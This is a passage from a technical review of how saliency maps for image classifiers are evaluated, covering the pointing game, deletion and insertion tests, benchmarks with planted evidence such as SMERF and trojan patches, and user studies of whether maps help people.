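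3. Repeat until the copy is identical to the original.
4. Compute the area in the same way. Here a high area is good, because confidence should rise early.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different filling for each test. Blurring would not work well for deletion, because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The insertion test starts from a blurred image because pasting pixels onto a blank canvas creates sharp edges that can mislead the classifier. These tests have their own weaknesses, because the scores depend on the filling and a half-erased photograph is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

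Neither test needs a box or a correct label. Petsiuk's team could therefore run them on ImageNet pictures for whatever category the classifier ranked highest, right or wrong. These are the average areas for ResNet50:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

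RISE also came first on both tests with VGG16, an older network. Its lead deserves some caution, because RISE computes its maps in a way similar to how the tests work.

### A worked example

The following classifier is invented. It looks at a photograph in which a car fills one half and a road fills the other. Let $c = 1$ if the car is visible and 0 if not, and let $r = 1$ if the road is visible and 0 if not. The confidence in "car" is the logistic function of a weighted sum:

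$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -3 + 2c + 3r.$$

| Visible | $z$ | Confidence in "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Car and road | 2 | 0.88 |
| Road alone | 0 | 0.50 |
| Car alone | −1 | 0.27 |
| Neither | −3 | 0.05 |

This classifier depends more on the road than on the car. Hiding the road in the full picture lowers its confidence by 0.61, compared with 0.38 for hiding the car.

Now compare two maps, one that ranks the road first and one that ranks the car first. Deletion takes two equal steps, because each half of the picture holds the same number of pixels. For the road-first map, the confidence goes from 0.88 to 0.27 to 0.05, and the area is

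$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{0.88 + 0.27}{2} + \tfrac{0.27 + 0.05}{2}\right) \approx 0.37.$$

For the car-first map, it goes from 0.88 to 0.50 to 0.05, and the area is about 0.48. To keep insertion simple, we assume the blurred picture shows neither car nor road.

| Map | Pointing game | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road first | Miss | 0.37 | 0.48 |
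| Car first | Hit | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The map that correctly describes the classifier misses in the pointing game but scores better on both of the other tests. RISE would produce this map, because if its masks show each half of the picture with probability 0.5, the classifier's average confidence is 0.69 when the road is visible and 0.57 when the car is visible.

An object detector that doesn't use the classifier would put its peak on the car and score a hit. It would still score a hit if the two weights were swapped, giving the car 3 and the road 2. The deletion areas of the two maps would then swap, because the car-first map would now be the correct one, but the pointing scores would not change. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, criticises localisation scores in general for the same reason, that they favour methods that highlight the foreground regardless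 of the model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that even a map that overlaps perfectly with the annotation can be unfaithful, because the model may rely on features outside the box.

The example proves only that the two kinds of test *can* disagree. How often they do depends on how much real classifiers rely on context. The example also makes deletion look slightly better than it is. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently. In the invented classifier, the parts contribute independently to $z$ but not to the confidence. Adding the car raises the confidence by 0.22 when the road is hidden and by 0.38 when it is visible. The road ranks higher in either case, but in a network where the importance of one part depends heavily on the others, there may be no single correct ranking.

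*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends running the pointing game alongside an "Alteration Game", which checks whether a map identifies regions relevant to the classifier. If a map does well on the Alteration Game but badly on the pointing game, the classifier may have learned to recognise the category in an effective but counterintuitive way. The road-first map in the invented example shows this pattern.

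### What a miss can mean

A miss has at least four possible causes, and the map for "sink" that peaked on the faucet could be an instance of any of them:

- **The model used context.** The faucet raised the score for "sink", and the map shows this correctly.
- **The map is wrong.** The network recognised the basin, but the attribution method put the peak on the faucet.
- **The map is too coarse.** The network used the rim of the basin, but one cell of the map covers both the rim and the base of the faucet, and the highest pixel fell on the wrong side of the outline.
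- **The annotation is incomplete.** The faucet is part of the sink, and the annotators left it out.

The first and last of these differ only in what people count as a sink. The network could behave identically in both cases.

Coarse maps cause some of the misses in the pointing game. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined maps from coarse and fine layers of the same network, which raised the pointing game score by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest. The classifier was the same throughout, so the extra hits came from a change in the maps, not in the evidence the classifier used.

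The form of the annotation also affects the score. In their detector study, Petsiuk and colleagues scored the same set of maps against two kinds of annotation. The peak fell inside the object's box for 96.6% of detections, but inside its exact outline for only 84.6%.

An average score over many pictures doesn't show what caused the misses. Sagemüller and Verdier faced this problem with their own method, which gradually replaces a picture with a blurred copy while trying to keep the classifier's answer the same for as long as possible. On 1,000 VOC pictures, it scored 84.3% in the pointing game, compared with 90.5% for Grad-CAM. They could not say whether the gap came from a basic limit of the method, from instability that they might still fix, or from greater sensitivity to odd behaviour in the classifier. If the last explanation is correct, the lower score doesn't indicate a defect in the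 method.

Researchers can test for the cause by erasing the faucet from the image. If the score for "sink" drops, the network was using the faucet. If the score barely moves, the map was probably wrong or too coarse, and a map from a finer layer may show which. Extending the outline to include the faucet would turn the miss into a hit without changing the network.

### Can averaging rescue the ranking?

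Defenders of the pointing game can accept all of this for single pictures and still trust the benchmark, because its purpose is to compare methods over thousands of pictures. If a good classifier usually relies on the object, the road and the faucet are exceptions that affect all methods alike. Petsiuk's team concedes part of this, writing that a good explanation should score high if the classifier has learned to rely on objects. Sagemüller and Verdier go further and take the high scores of existing methods as a sign that classifiers do base their decisions on the objects to a significant degree.

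A simple model shows what the reply needs. Let $q$ be the share of pictures in which the classifier's strongest evidence lies on the object. Let $a$ be the probability that a method's peak finds the strongest evidence, and assume that it is the same wherever that evidence lies. Let $b$ be the probability that a peak in the wrong place lands on the object anyway. The expected pointing score is then

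$$s = aq + (1 - a)b = b + a(q - b).$$

If $q$ is greater than $b$, and $b$ is the same for every method, the more accurate method gets the higher score. In that case, the defenders are right about the ranking, even though some hits and misses are undeserved.

Both conditions can fail. In an invented example with $q = 0.9$, one method finds the strongest evidence 80% of the time and half of its wrong peaks land on the object, so it scores 0.82. Another finds the evidence only 60% of the time but tends to highlight foreground objects, so 90% of its wrong peaks land on the object and it scores 0.90. And if $q$ is no higher than $b$, greater accuracy doesn't raise the score. The centre of the image lands on the object 69.5% of the time on VOC. If wrong peaks land on it about as often, then even with $q = 0.9$ a method that is always right scores only about 20 points higher than one that is always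 wrong.

The reply therefore needs a measurement of $q$ for the classifier in question, and saliency maps can't provide it. A high pointing score could arise because the classifier relied on objects or because the method favours objects regardless, so Sagemüller and Verdier's inference is only suggestive. Hiding the background or the object and recording the change in the classifier's output would provide independent evidence. This has to be done for each classifier, because the ranking of methods can change from one to another. In the VOC results that Petsiuk and colleagues list, the gradient map beats deconvolution with VGG16 (76.0% against 75.5%) but loses to it with ResNet50 (65.8% against 73.0%).

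It also needs evidence that the methods don't differ much in $b$. One check is to replace the network's learned parameters with random numbers and compute the maps again. If a method still points at objects, those hits don't come from what the classifier learned. Petsiuk and Jain's team ran this check on their detector maps, which became unintelligible, as they should. Shahbodaghkhan's team found that maps made by decomposing a network's activations barely change when the final part of the classifier is random. Such a map could keep scoring hits without explaining why the classifier chose one category over another.

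Finally, the ranking should agree with one from a different kind of test, but in an early comparison it did not. Samek's team found that layer-wise relevance propagation did better than gradient maps and deconvolution when they perturbed regions of the picture. A year later, Zhang's team found that it did worse than both in the pointing game on VOC. The two teams used different photographs and partly different networks, which may explain the conflict. To decide which ranking is right, researchers need pictures for which they already know what the classifier relies on.

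## Benchmarks in which the model's evidence is known

Researchers can make the pointing game a fair test of faithfulness by building a dataset in which only certain features predict the label, training a model on it, and checking that the model relies on those features. They can then score saliency maps against those features, using the same formulas as before.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) motivates this approach with a classifier that recognises baseball bats. People expect a saliency map to highlight the bat, but the classifier may have learned to answer "bat" whenever a hitter and a glove are both present. The correct map would then highlight the hitter and the glove but not the bat, and an ordinary pointing test would score it as a miss. Unlike in the car and road example, the evidence here is a combination of two things.

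### Letters and boxes

SMERF, the benchmark from Kim's team, replaces the baseball scene with white shapes on a black image of 64 by 64 pixels. A letter stands for the bat, a 10-by-10-pixel box for the glove, and a 4-by-4-pixel box for the hitter. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, called buckets. The positions of the shapes vary at random within a bucket.

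The team then chooses a rule for labelling each bucket. Under *no reliance*, the label depends only on the letter, as when a classifier uses only the bat. Under *full reliance*, it depends only on the boxes. Under *conditional reliance*, one box determines whether the label depends on the letter or the other box, as when a classifier uses the glove if a hitter is present and the bat otherwise. A setting is simple if the label depends on one object and complex if it depends on several.

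| Setting | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Simple, no reliance | 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Simple, full reliance | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex, full reliance | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional 1 | With the small box: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0. Without it: use the letter |
| Conditional 2 | With the large box: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0. Without it: use the letter |
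| Conditional 3 | With the small box: use the letter. Without it: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional 4 | With the large box: use the letter. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 |

Some rules give no answer for some buckets, such as images without a letter when the rule depends on the letter, and the team leaves those cases out.

The team tested each network on new images from each bucket separately to verify that it had learned the rule. Accuracy was close to perfect in most buckets and never below 90%. Many pairs of buckets differ by a single object, so these results show which objects change the network's answer. In the complex full-reliance setting, for example, removing either box changes the answer, while adding a letter almost never does. The correct map for an image with both boxes therefore highlights the boxes and not the letter.

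The correct region is harder to define in the conditional settings. For example, under the rule "Conditional 2", an image with the large box and a B has the label 0 because the large box is present and the small one is missing. Kim's team counts only the large box as correct, but the missing box is also evidence, and it has no pixels to highlight. The B would also determine the answer if the large box were hidden. Some methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. By that definition, the B should get some credit. Of the 15 method variants the team tested, 13 had their worst result on images of this kind, and most of them gave the letter more weight than the box. Part of that may reflect a different definition of importance rather than an error.

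### What ten methods recovered

The team tested ten methods, including gradient maps, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. They measured the share of each map's mass that fell on the correct objects, and the IoU between those objects and the map's top pixels, taking as many pixels as the objects cover. They set the passing threshold at 0.5 for both measures, a level they consider lenient for such simple pictures.

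In the simple settings, most methods passed on average, but gradient maps, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation put too little of their mass on the right object. In the complex settings, every method's average IoU fell below 0.5. Results were slightly better when measured by share of mass, with Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT still narrowly reaching 0.5 on average. But those averages include many failures, and only one variant of relevance propagation, in one complex setting, passed in every bucket that mixed relevant and irrelevant objects.

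Even in the simple settings, the methods shifted some of the importance onto objects that the network's answer didn't depend on. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule. In a talk on the work, Kim and colleagues showed maps for four models and asked whether any of the models relied only on the text. Users of saliency maps would want to answer this kind of question, but they can't do so with maps that highlight everything.

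The drop from simple to complex settings also appeared with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, and with networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to fool a classifier.

### Making one feature the only route to the label

SMERF's guarantee comes partly from its empty backgrounds. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to get a similar guarantee with photographs, by making the original content useless for predicting the label:

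1. Collect photographs of two bird species that classifiers often confuse.
2. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content now has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, this is no better than guessing.
3. Alter the photographs in one of the new classes, for instance by adding a watermark.
4. Train a network and check that its accuracy on new photographs is well above the limit.

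A network that passes the last step must be using the alteration. With 200 test photographs and $r = 0.5$, the chance that a network that doesn't use the watermark gets 95% right is less than 1 in $10^{40}$.

They also treat the absence of a feature as possible evidence. Suppose one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has one along the bottom edge. A network could check only the top edge and choose the second class whenever there is no watermark there, so the correct region for every picture must include both edges. Zhou's team criticises earlier benchmarks for counting only the feature that is present, because this can cause a correct map to be marked wrong.

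They trained 100 networks using five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue. In 70% of the runs, the network reached an accuracy above 95%. A correct map for those networks should have nearly all its importance inside the altered region. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did best of the five methods tested. On average, it put 69% of the importance inside regions that covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a map with the same value everywhere.

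The guarantee weakens when $r$ is above 0.5, because the bird is then evidence too and the correct division of credit is no longer known. Under the Shapley value, the altered region should receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit if the network is near-perfect, so at $r = 0.8$ any share of 70% or more would be acceptable.

In CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, the question determines which part of the image is the evidence. A network receives a computer-generated scene with 3 to 10 objects and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The correct region is the sphere. A question about another object in the same scene has a different correct region, so an explanation method can't score well by highlighting whatever stands out. The network correctly answered 98.2% of 39,761 such questions. The benchmark also has 100,000 harder questions that may involve several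 objects.

The guarantee is strongest for questions about colour, because the colours are random and the network can find the answer only on the object itself. It is weaker for shape, because an object's shadow also reveals its shape. The masks leave the shadows out, a problem the team acknowledges. They compared maps for colour questions with maps for all questions and found similar scores, which they took as evidence that the network mainly uses the target object for every type of question. But this check relies on the same saliency methods that the benchmark is supposed to test. Erasing the shadows and asking the questions again would provide better evidence.

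### Checking reliance by changing the picture

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from COCO, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 10 objects appears equally often in each of the 10 scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 pictures. They then removed the object or the scene to check what each network relied on:

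| Test pictures | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%. The object network clearly needs the object and the scene network doesn't, so a good method should give the dog much more importance for the object network than for the scene network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference among the saliency methods. Guided Backpropagation barely distinguished between the networks and kept tracing the dog's edges.

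This guarantee concerns relative importance. It doesn't establish which of the dog's pixels matter, or that the dog has no effect on the scene network. Removing the pasted object raised the scene network's confidence for 86.7% of the pictures it had classified correctly, so the object usually counted against the right answer. A map that showed the strength of an influence regardless of its direction would correctly highlight the object.

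In a second experiment, Yang and Kim made the dog a clue to the scene by pasting it into every bamboo forest and into varying numbers of the other scene types. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When at least seven of the ten scene types had dogs, removing the dog made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could solve this task from the background alone, so the dataset doesn't force it to use the dog. The fall in accuracy shows that the network did use the dog, though it still classified most bamboo forests correctly without it.

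The same limitation applies to the detector that Petsiuk and colleagues trained on marked fire hydrants. They placed a dot at the top-left corner of the box around every hydrant and at the top-right corner of the box around every stop sign. On ordinary pictures without dots, the detector's average precision fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, relative to its usual level, and other categories were unaffected. The detector had learned to use the dots but still recognised most hydrants without them. When the team moved the dot away from the hydrant, the detector falsely detected a hydrant in the background, and the map for that detection highlighted the dot. The map is convincing for that picture because moving the dot produced the error. However, the experiment provides only examples of this kind, without a score over many pictures.

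In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted much stronger associations, known as trojans, in a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They added a small patch to one in every 3,000 training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. After training, the classifier labelled pictures "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time when a smiley face was pasted anywhere in them. The other three patches worked between 92% and 98% of the time. These rates are good evidence that the patch causes the label, and the rest of each picture is an ordinary photograph.

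The team compared the maps from 16 methods with the location of the patch, and used a simple edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and gradient maps, did modestly better than it on average.

Two of the four patches work only on a certain kind of object. For example, a green star makes the network answer "orangutan" when it appears on a picture of a wallet, so the wallet is part of the evidence. But the reference region contains only the star, so a map that highlights both the star and the wallet loses points. Even for the smiley face, the network may use only the eyes or the yellow colour, while the reference region covers the whole patch.

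*FunnyBirds* (2023) makes removal easier by using computer-generated birds. Its 50 species are combinations of five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Researchers can remove a part cleanly and see how the classifier's output changes. Every complete bird has all five parts, so a bird without a beak can't be mistaken for a species that never had one. Testing the particular classifier this way is better than assuming that it uses what the designers intended. But removing one part at a time can miss redundant evidence. If the beak and the tail each identify the species, removing either one may change nothing, although the classifier uses both.

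### Cutting the connections

A grid of photographs can also serve as a pointing test with a known answer. In the Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG, researchers join pictures of different categories into one image and compute a method's map for one category. The score is the share of the map's positive mass in the matching cell, so a uniform map scores 0.25 on a grid of four pictures. The test needs no bounding boxes, and context inside the cell, such as a road in the same picture as a car, counts as correct.

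GridPG assumes that the other cells contain no evidence for the category. To make that likely, researchers use only pictures that the network classifies with high confidence. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows how the assumption can still fail. When a grid contained two breeds of dog, features of one dog raised the network's score for the other breed. A map that highlights both dogs may then be correct, but GridPG penalizes it.

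Their alternative, DiFull, changes the network so that it processes each cell separately and gives each one its own final classification stage, with no connections from the other cells. Pixels in one cell therefore can't affect another cell's score. The team also puts the same category in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling that category. Grad-CAM, for example, highlighted a butterfly in a cell that had no connection to the output it was explaining.

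No other benchmark here has such a firm guarantee, because it follows from the network's structure, not from what the network learned. But it only rules out the other cells, so a map that stays inside the right cell gets full marks even if it highlights an irrelevant patch of sky. Ordinary networks also don't process parts of a picture in isolation. Rao's team offers an intermediate version, DiPart, in which features near the borders can still influence neighbouring cells.

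### Pixels that matter but say nothing about the label

Planting the evidence for a label doesn't quite determine what a model will use. Haufe and colleagues raised the problem for linear models of brain recordings. Suppose that a model receives two inputs,

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise},$$

and that the label depends only on the signal. The model can recover the signal perfectly by computing $x_1 - x_2$. It needs $x_2$ to cancel the noise, even though $x_2$ says nothing about the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

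Let the signal be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let the noise be 1 or −1 by a coin toss. There are four equally likely cases:

| Signal | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Someone who sees only $x_2$ can only guess the class. With only $x_1$, they would be right 75% of the time, because the class is still uncertain when $x_1 = 0$. With both, they would always be right.

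No single importance score for $x_2$ can be true to both the model and the data. Changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ by one unit changes the output by the same amount, so an explanation that is *true to the model* must give them equal weight. But $x_2$ has no connection to the label, so it must get no weight in an explanation that is *true to the data*.

The right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. If $x_2$ is a sensor that picks up only electrical interference, a neuroscientist who sees a high weight on it might wrongly conclude that the brain area beneath it is involved in the task. The neuroscientist wants an explanation that is true to the data. An engineer who wants to know what happens when that sensor breaks needs one that is true to the model, because the model's predictions will get worse without the sensor.

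A similar problem can arise with the altered bird photographs if the alteration brightens a patch in one class. Photographs vary in brightness anyway, so a network can detect the change more reliably by comparing the patch with its surroundings. The surroundings play the role of $x_2$, because they carry no information about the randomised label but the network needs them. Zhou's team counts all importance outside the altered region as misleading, so a map that correctly showed the comparison would score lower. The same could happen in CLEVR-XAI if a network used the grey floor to judge the lighting before naming a colour.

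SMERF's black background avoids the problem, because pixels that never vary can't help cancel noise. DiFull avoids it between cells by removing the connections between them. For other benchmarks, researchers can test for it by changing the supposedly irrelevant region. Yang and Kim's object network did slightly better on plain grey backgrounds than on real scenes, so it didn't need the scenery for comparison.

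### Why the rankings still differ

Layer-wise relevance propagation did better than gradient maps and deconvolution in the perturbation test by Samek's team, but worse than both in the pointing game. The CLEVR-XAI results are consistent with the perturbation test. On questions about a single object, the average share of the heatmap's mass on that object was 0.85 for relevance propagation, 0.49 for gradient maps and 0.18 for deconvolution. Relevance propagation also did better than the other two in SMERF's simple settings. In the trojan test, however, gradient maps were among the methods that beat the edge detector, and relevance propagation was not.

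Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of rules that relevance propagation uses to pass a score back through the network. Arras and colleagues note that Excitation Backprop, the method from the 2016 pointing game paper, is equivalent to relevance propagation with one specific rule in every layer. The 2016 table therefore compares two versions of the same method, which finished 6.5 points apart on VOC. Another rule, used in every layer, did very poorly in CLEVR-XAI. Rao and colleagues found that relevance propagation can beat all other methods, but only with carefully chosen rules.

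The CLEVR-XAI team used the benchmark itself to choose the settings behind its reported scores. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a suitable reference image but only 0.27 with a black one, which the method's inventors had used. Someone explaining an ordinary classifier has no ground truth for choosing the settings, so they should expect less accurate explanations than these scores suggest.

Grad-CAM's results vary even more. It was the best saliency method at telling Yang and Kim's two networks apart, but in CLEVR-XAI it put only 9% of its mass on the target object. Object size explains some of this gap. Yang and Kim scaled their objects to between a third and a half of the scene, which suits a coarse map, while many CLEVR objects are tiny. For large CLEVR objects, Grad-CAM's share rose to 29%. The two benchmarks also measure different things. Yang and Kim test whether a map changes when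 the model does, and a blurry map can do well on that test without fitting an object's outline.

When the model's evidence is known, an explanation method's bad score can't be attributed to the model using something else. Even so, no single ranking of methods suits every purpose.

### Do the results carry over to photographs?

The main objection to these benchmarks is that letters, boxes and watermarks are too unlike the evidence in real photographs. Kim's team tested part of this objection by replacing SMERF's black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, while keeping the letters, boxes and rules. The methods did worse, with all of them scoring far below 0.5 in their worst buckets even in the simple settings. Their scores were still lower in the complex settings. Backgrounds of random noise also lowered the scores.

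Kim and colleagues conclude that SMERF gives a rough upper limit on how well a method will do in more realistic conditions. Yang and Kim similarly argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. The stadium results support this for SMERF, but the objects of interest were still artificial. Artificial tests are also not always easier. Grad-CAM failed on tiny CLEVR objects, but we can infer little from that about how it would do on a photograph of one large dog.

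Saliency methods often miss evidence that a model is known to use, in artificial scenes and also in bird photographs with randomised labels and ImageNet pictures with trojan patches. In the bird photographs and ImageNet pictures, however, the planted feature is a single, local alteration. Explaining a classifier that combines a little evidence from the road, the sky and the shape of the car is a different problem, and SMERF's complex settings suggest that it is harder.

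Planted features may also be easier to find than real shortcuts. Zhou's team varied how visible their alterations were, for instance by changing the size of the watermark's lettering. The networks relied on the alterations in every case, but SHAP found conspicuous watermarks more reliably than faint ones. This makes it less useful for finding unknown flaws, since people can spot a conspicuous watermark without a saliency map.

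Zhou's team therefore recommends a "dry run" in which developers, before explaining the actual model, train similar models that are certain to rely on a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. A hospital could add a faint mark to some of its X-rays, randomise the labels and train a network to use the mark. If the method fails to highlight the mark in this test, a map of the real model that highlights no such marks is not evidence that the model doesn't use them.

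## The case for testing whether explanations help people

Even if the hospital's engineers found that their method highlights the planted mark, they still wouldn't know whether a colleague looking at the maps would notice it or act on it. The fourth position in the dispute is that agreement with people and faithfulness to the model are both proxies for what matters, which is whether people who have the explanation do something better than people who don't.

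### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers who take this position usually start from three levels of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. For instance, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so people want to check its reasoning instead. Explanations therefore have a purpose, and researchers can test whether they serve it.

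- **Application-grounded evaluation:** experts do the real task, or part of it, with the explanations. Doctors might diagnose patients, for example. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people would help.
- **Human-grounded evaluation:** lay people do a simplified task. They might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
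- **Functionally grounded evaluation:** nobody takes part, and a formula scores the explanation.

The pointing game and the deletion test belong to the third level. Doshi-Velez and Kim think formulas are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, though they also accept formulas for immature methods and where experiments would be unethical. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists only marked the correct regions, so the study did not test whether the maps improve a diagnosis.

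### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether the pointing game predicts any benefit to people. They showed 320 lay users a photograph, the label that a ResNet-34 classifier gave it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some users also saw a Grad-CAM map or a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the confidence high. Others saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted category. Another group saw maps from a salient-object detector, a program that marks whatever stands out in a photograph without using the classifier.

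These are the average percentages of right decisions, over a mix of ordinary and adversarial images:

| Aid, besides the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, users' performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map. Users shown the detector's maps, which contain no information about the classifier, did about as well as those shown Grad-CAM's. On dog breeds, users shown Extremal Perturbation maps and users shown the similar photographs both did significantly worse than users shown no explanation.

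The maps appear more helpful on ordinary ImageNet photographs alone. After weighting the photographs by how often each kind occurs, people with maps were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the classifier working alone with a confidence threshold, compared with 4 points for people without maps. But the detector's users were among those who gained, so part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object.

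Localisation scores hardly predicted which maps helped users. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with users' accuracy was 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.22 for IoU. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on either dataset, all the correlations lay between −0.12 and 0.07. This is good evidence against a strong link, but the team computed the correlations only on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, where the right decision was always to accept the label. A well-placed peak therefore did little to persuade people of a correct label, but it might still help them catch a wrong one. Some maps also had as few as two users, which makes the accuracy figures noisy and pushes the correlations towards zero.

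Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) looked at wrong predictions directly in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations). They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each and hid the names of the categories so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

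A little arithmetic shows how small that difference is. If a classifier is right with probability $p$, a person who judges at those rates is right with probability

$$0.724\,p + 0.328\,(1-p) = 0.328 + 0.396\,p.$$

For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, this gives 64%, so the person would do better to accept every prediction. The person's judgement beats both accepting every prediction and rejecting every prediction only if $p$ is between about 0.48 and 0.54.

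In the other task, participants saw four predictions for one picture, each with its own map, and tried to pick the correct one. Guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM maps of bird pictures, they scored 71.2% when the classifier's first choice was correct, but 26.4% when it was wrong, so the maps gave almost no help when users most need it.

HIVE also compared people's answers with scores from the pointing game, its energy-based version and IoU. Participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with any of these scores, and their choices among four maps had no meaningful relationship to them either. Participants were slightly less accurate when told what the picture showed. HIVE suggests this may be because knowing the name led them to prefer maps that lined up neatly with the object, which was a poor guide to the right answer.

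### Predicting what a model will do

A person who understands a classifier should be able to say how it will label a new picture. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each. They then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without maps. The team measured usefulness after $K$ training pictures as

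$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})},$$

and combined the three sessions into one score. A score above 1 means that the maps helped. A control group saw maps that ignored the classifier and showed only what is visually conspicuous.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
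|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. This is the best result for saliency maps in any of these experiments. To show what the classifier relied on, the maps had to highlight areas outside the animal, which the pointing game counts as misses.

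Faithfulness scores predicted usefulness no better. Colin and colleagues found a weak, possibly negative relationship between usefulness and the deletion score. In the husky and leaf tasks, some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. With only six methods and three tasks, the negative trend could be due to chance. The result could also mean either that faithfulness matters less to people than researchers assume or that deletion measures it poorly.

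The fox task suggests a third factor. A map shows where the evidence is, but not what about that region mattered. Someone who learns that a classifier uses the ears still doesn't know whether it uses their length, colour or shape. The team found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, and the foxes' regions looked very similar.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) largely confirm the mismatch in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* They showed 166 graduates in information and communication technology maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, and asked them to judge how accurately a classifier would label different pictures. The Grad-CAM group did best, although Guided Backpropagation had the best automatic scores for both faithfulness and localisation. The three groups did not differ in trust or satisfaction. Some automatic scores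 correlated with people's performance, but often in a direction that made little sense. Because every group saw maps, the experiment can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them is better than no map. Grad-CAM also came first in Yang and Kim's benchmark of known evidence.

### Finding a flaw that nobody mentioned

In the husky task, participants could discover the flaw by comparing the maps with the classifier's mistakes, but an engineer checking a new model may never see a mistake. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it uses a hospital tag on the X-rays to do so.

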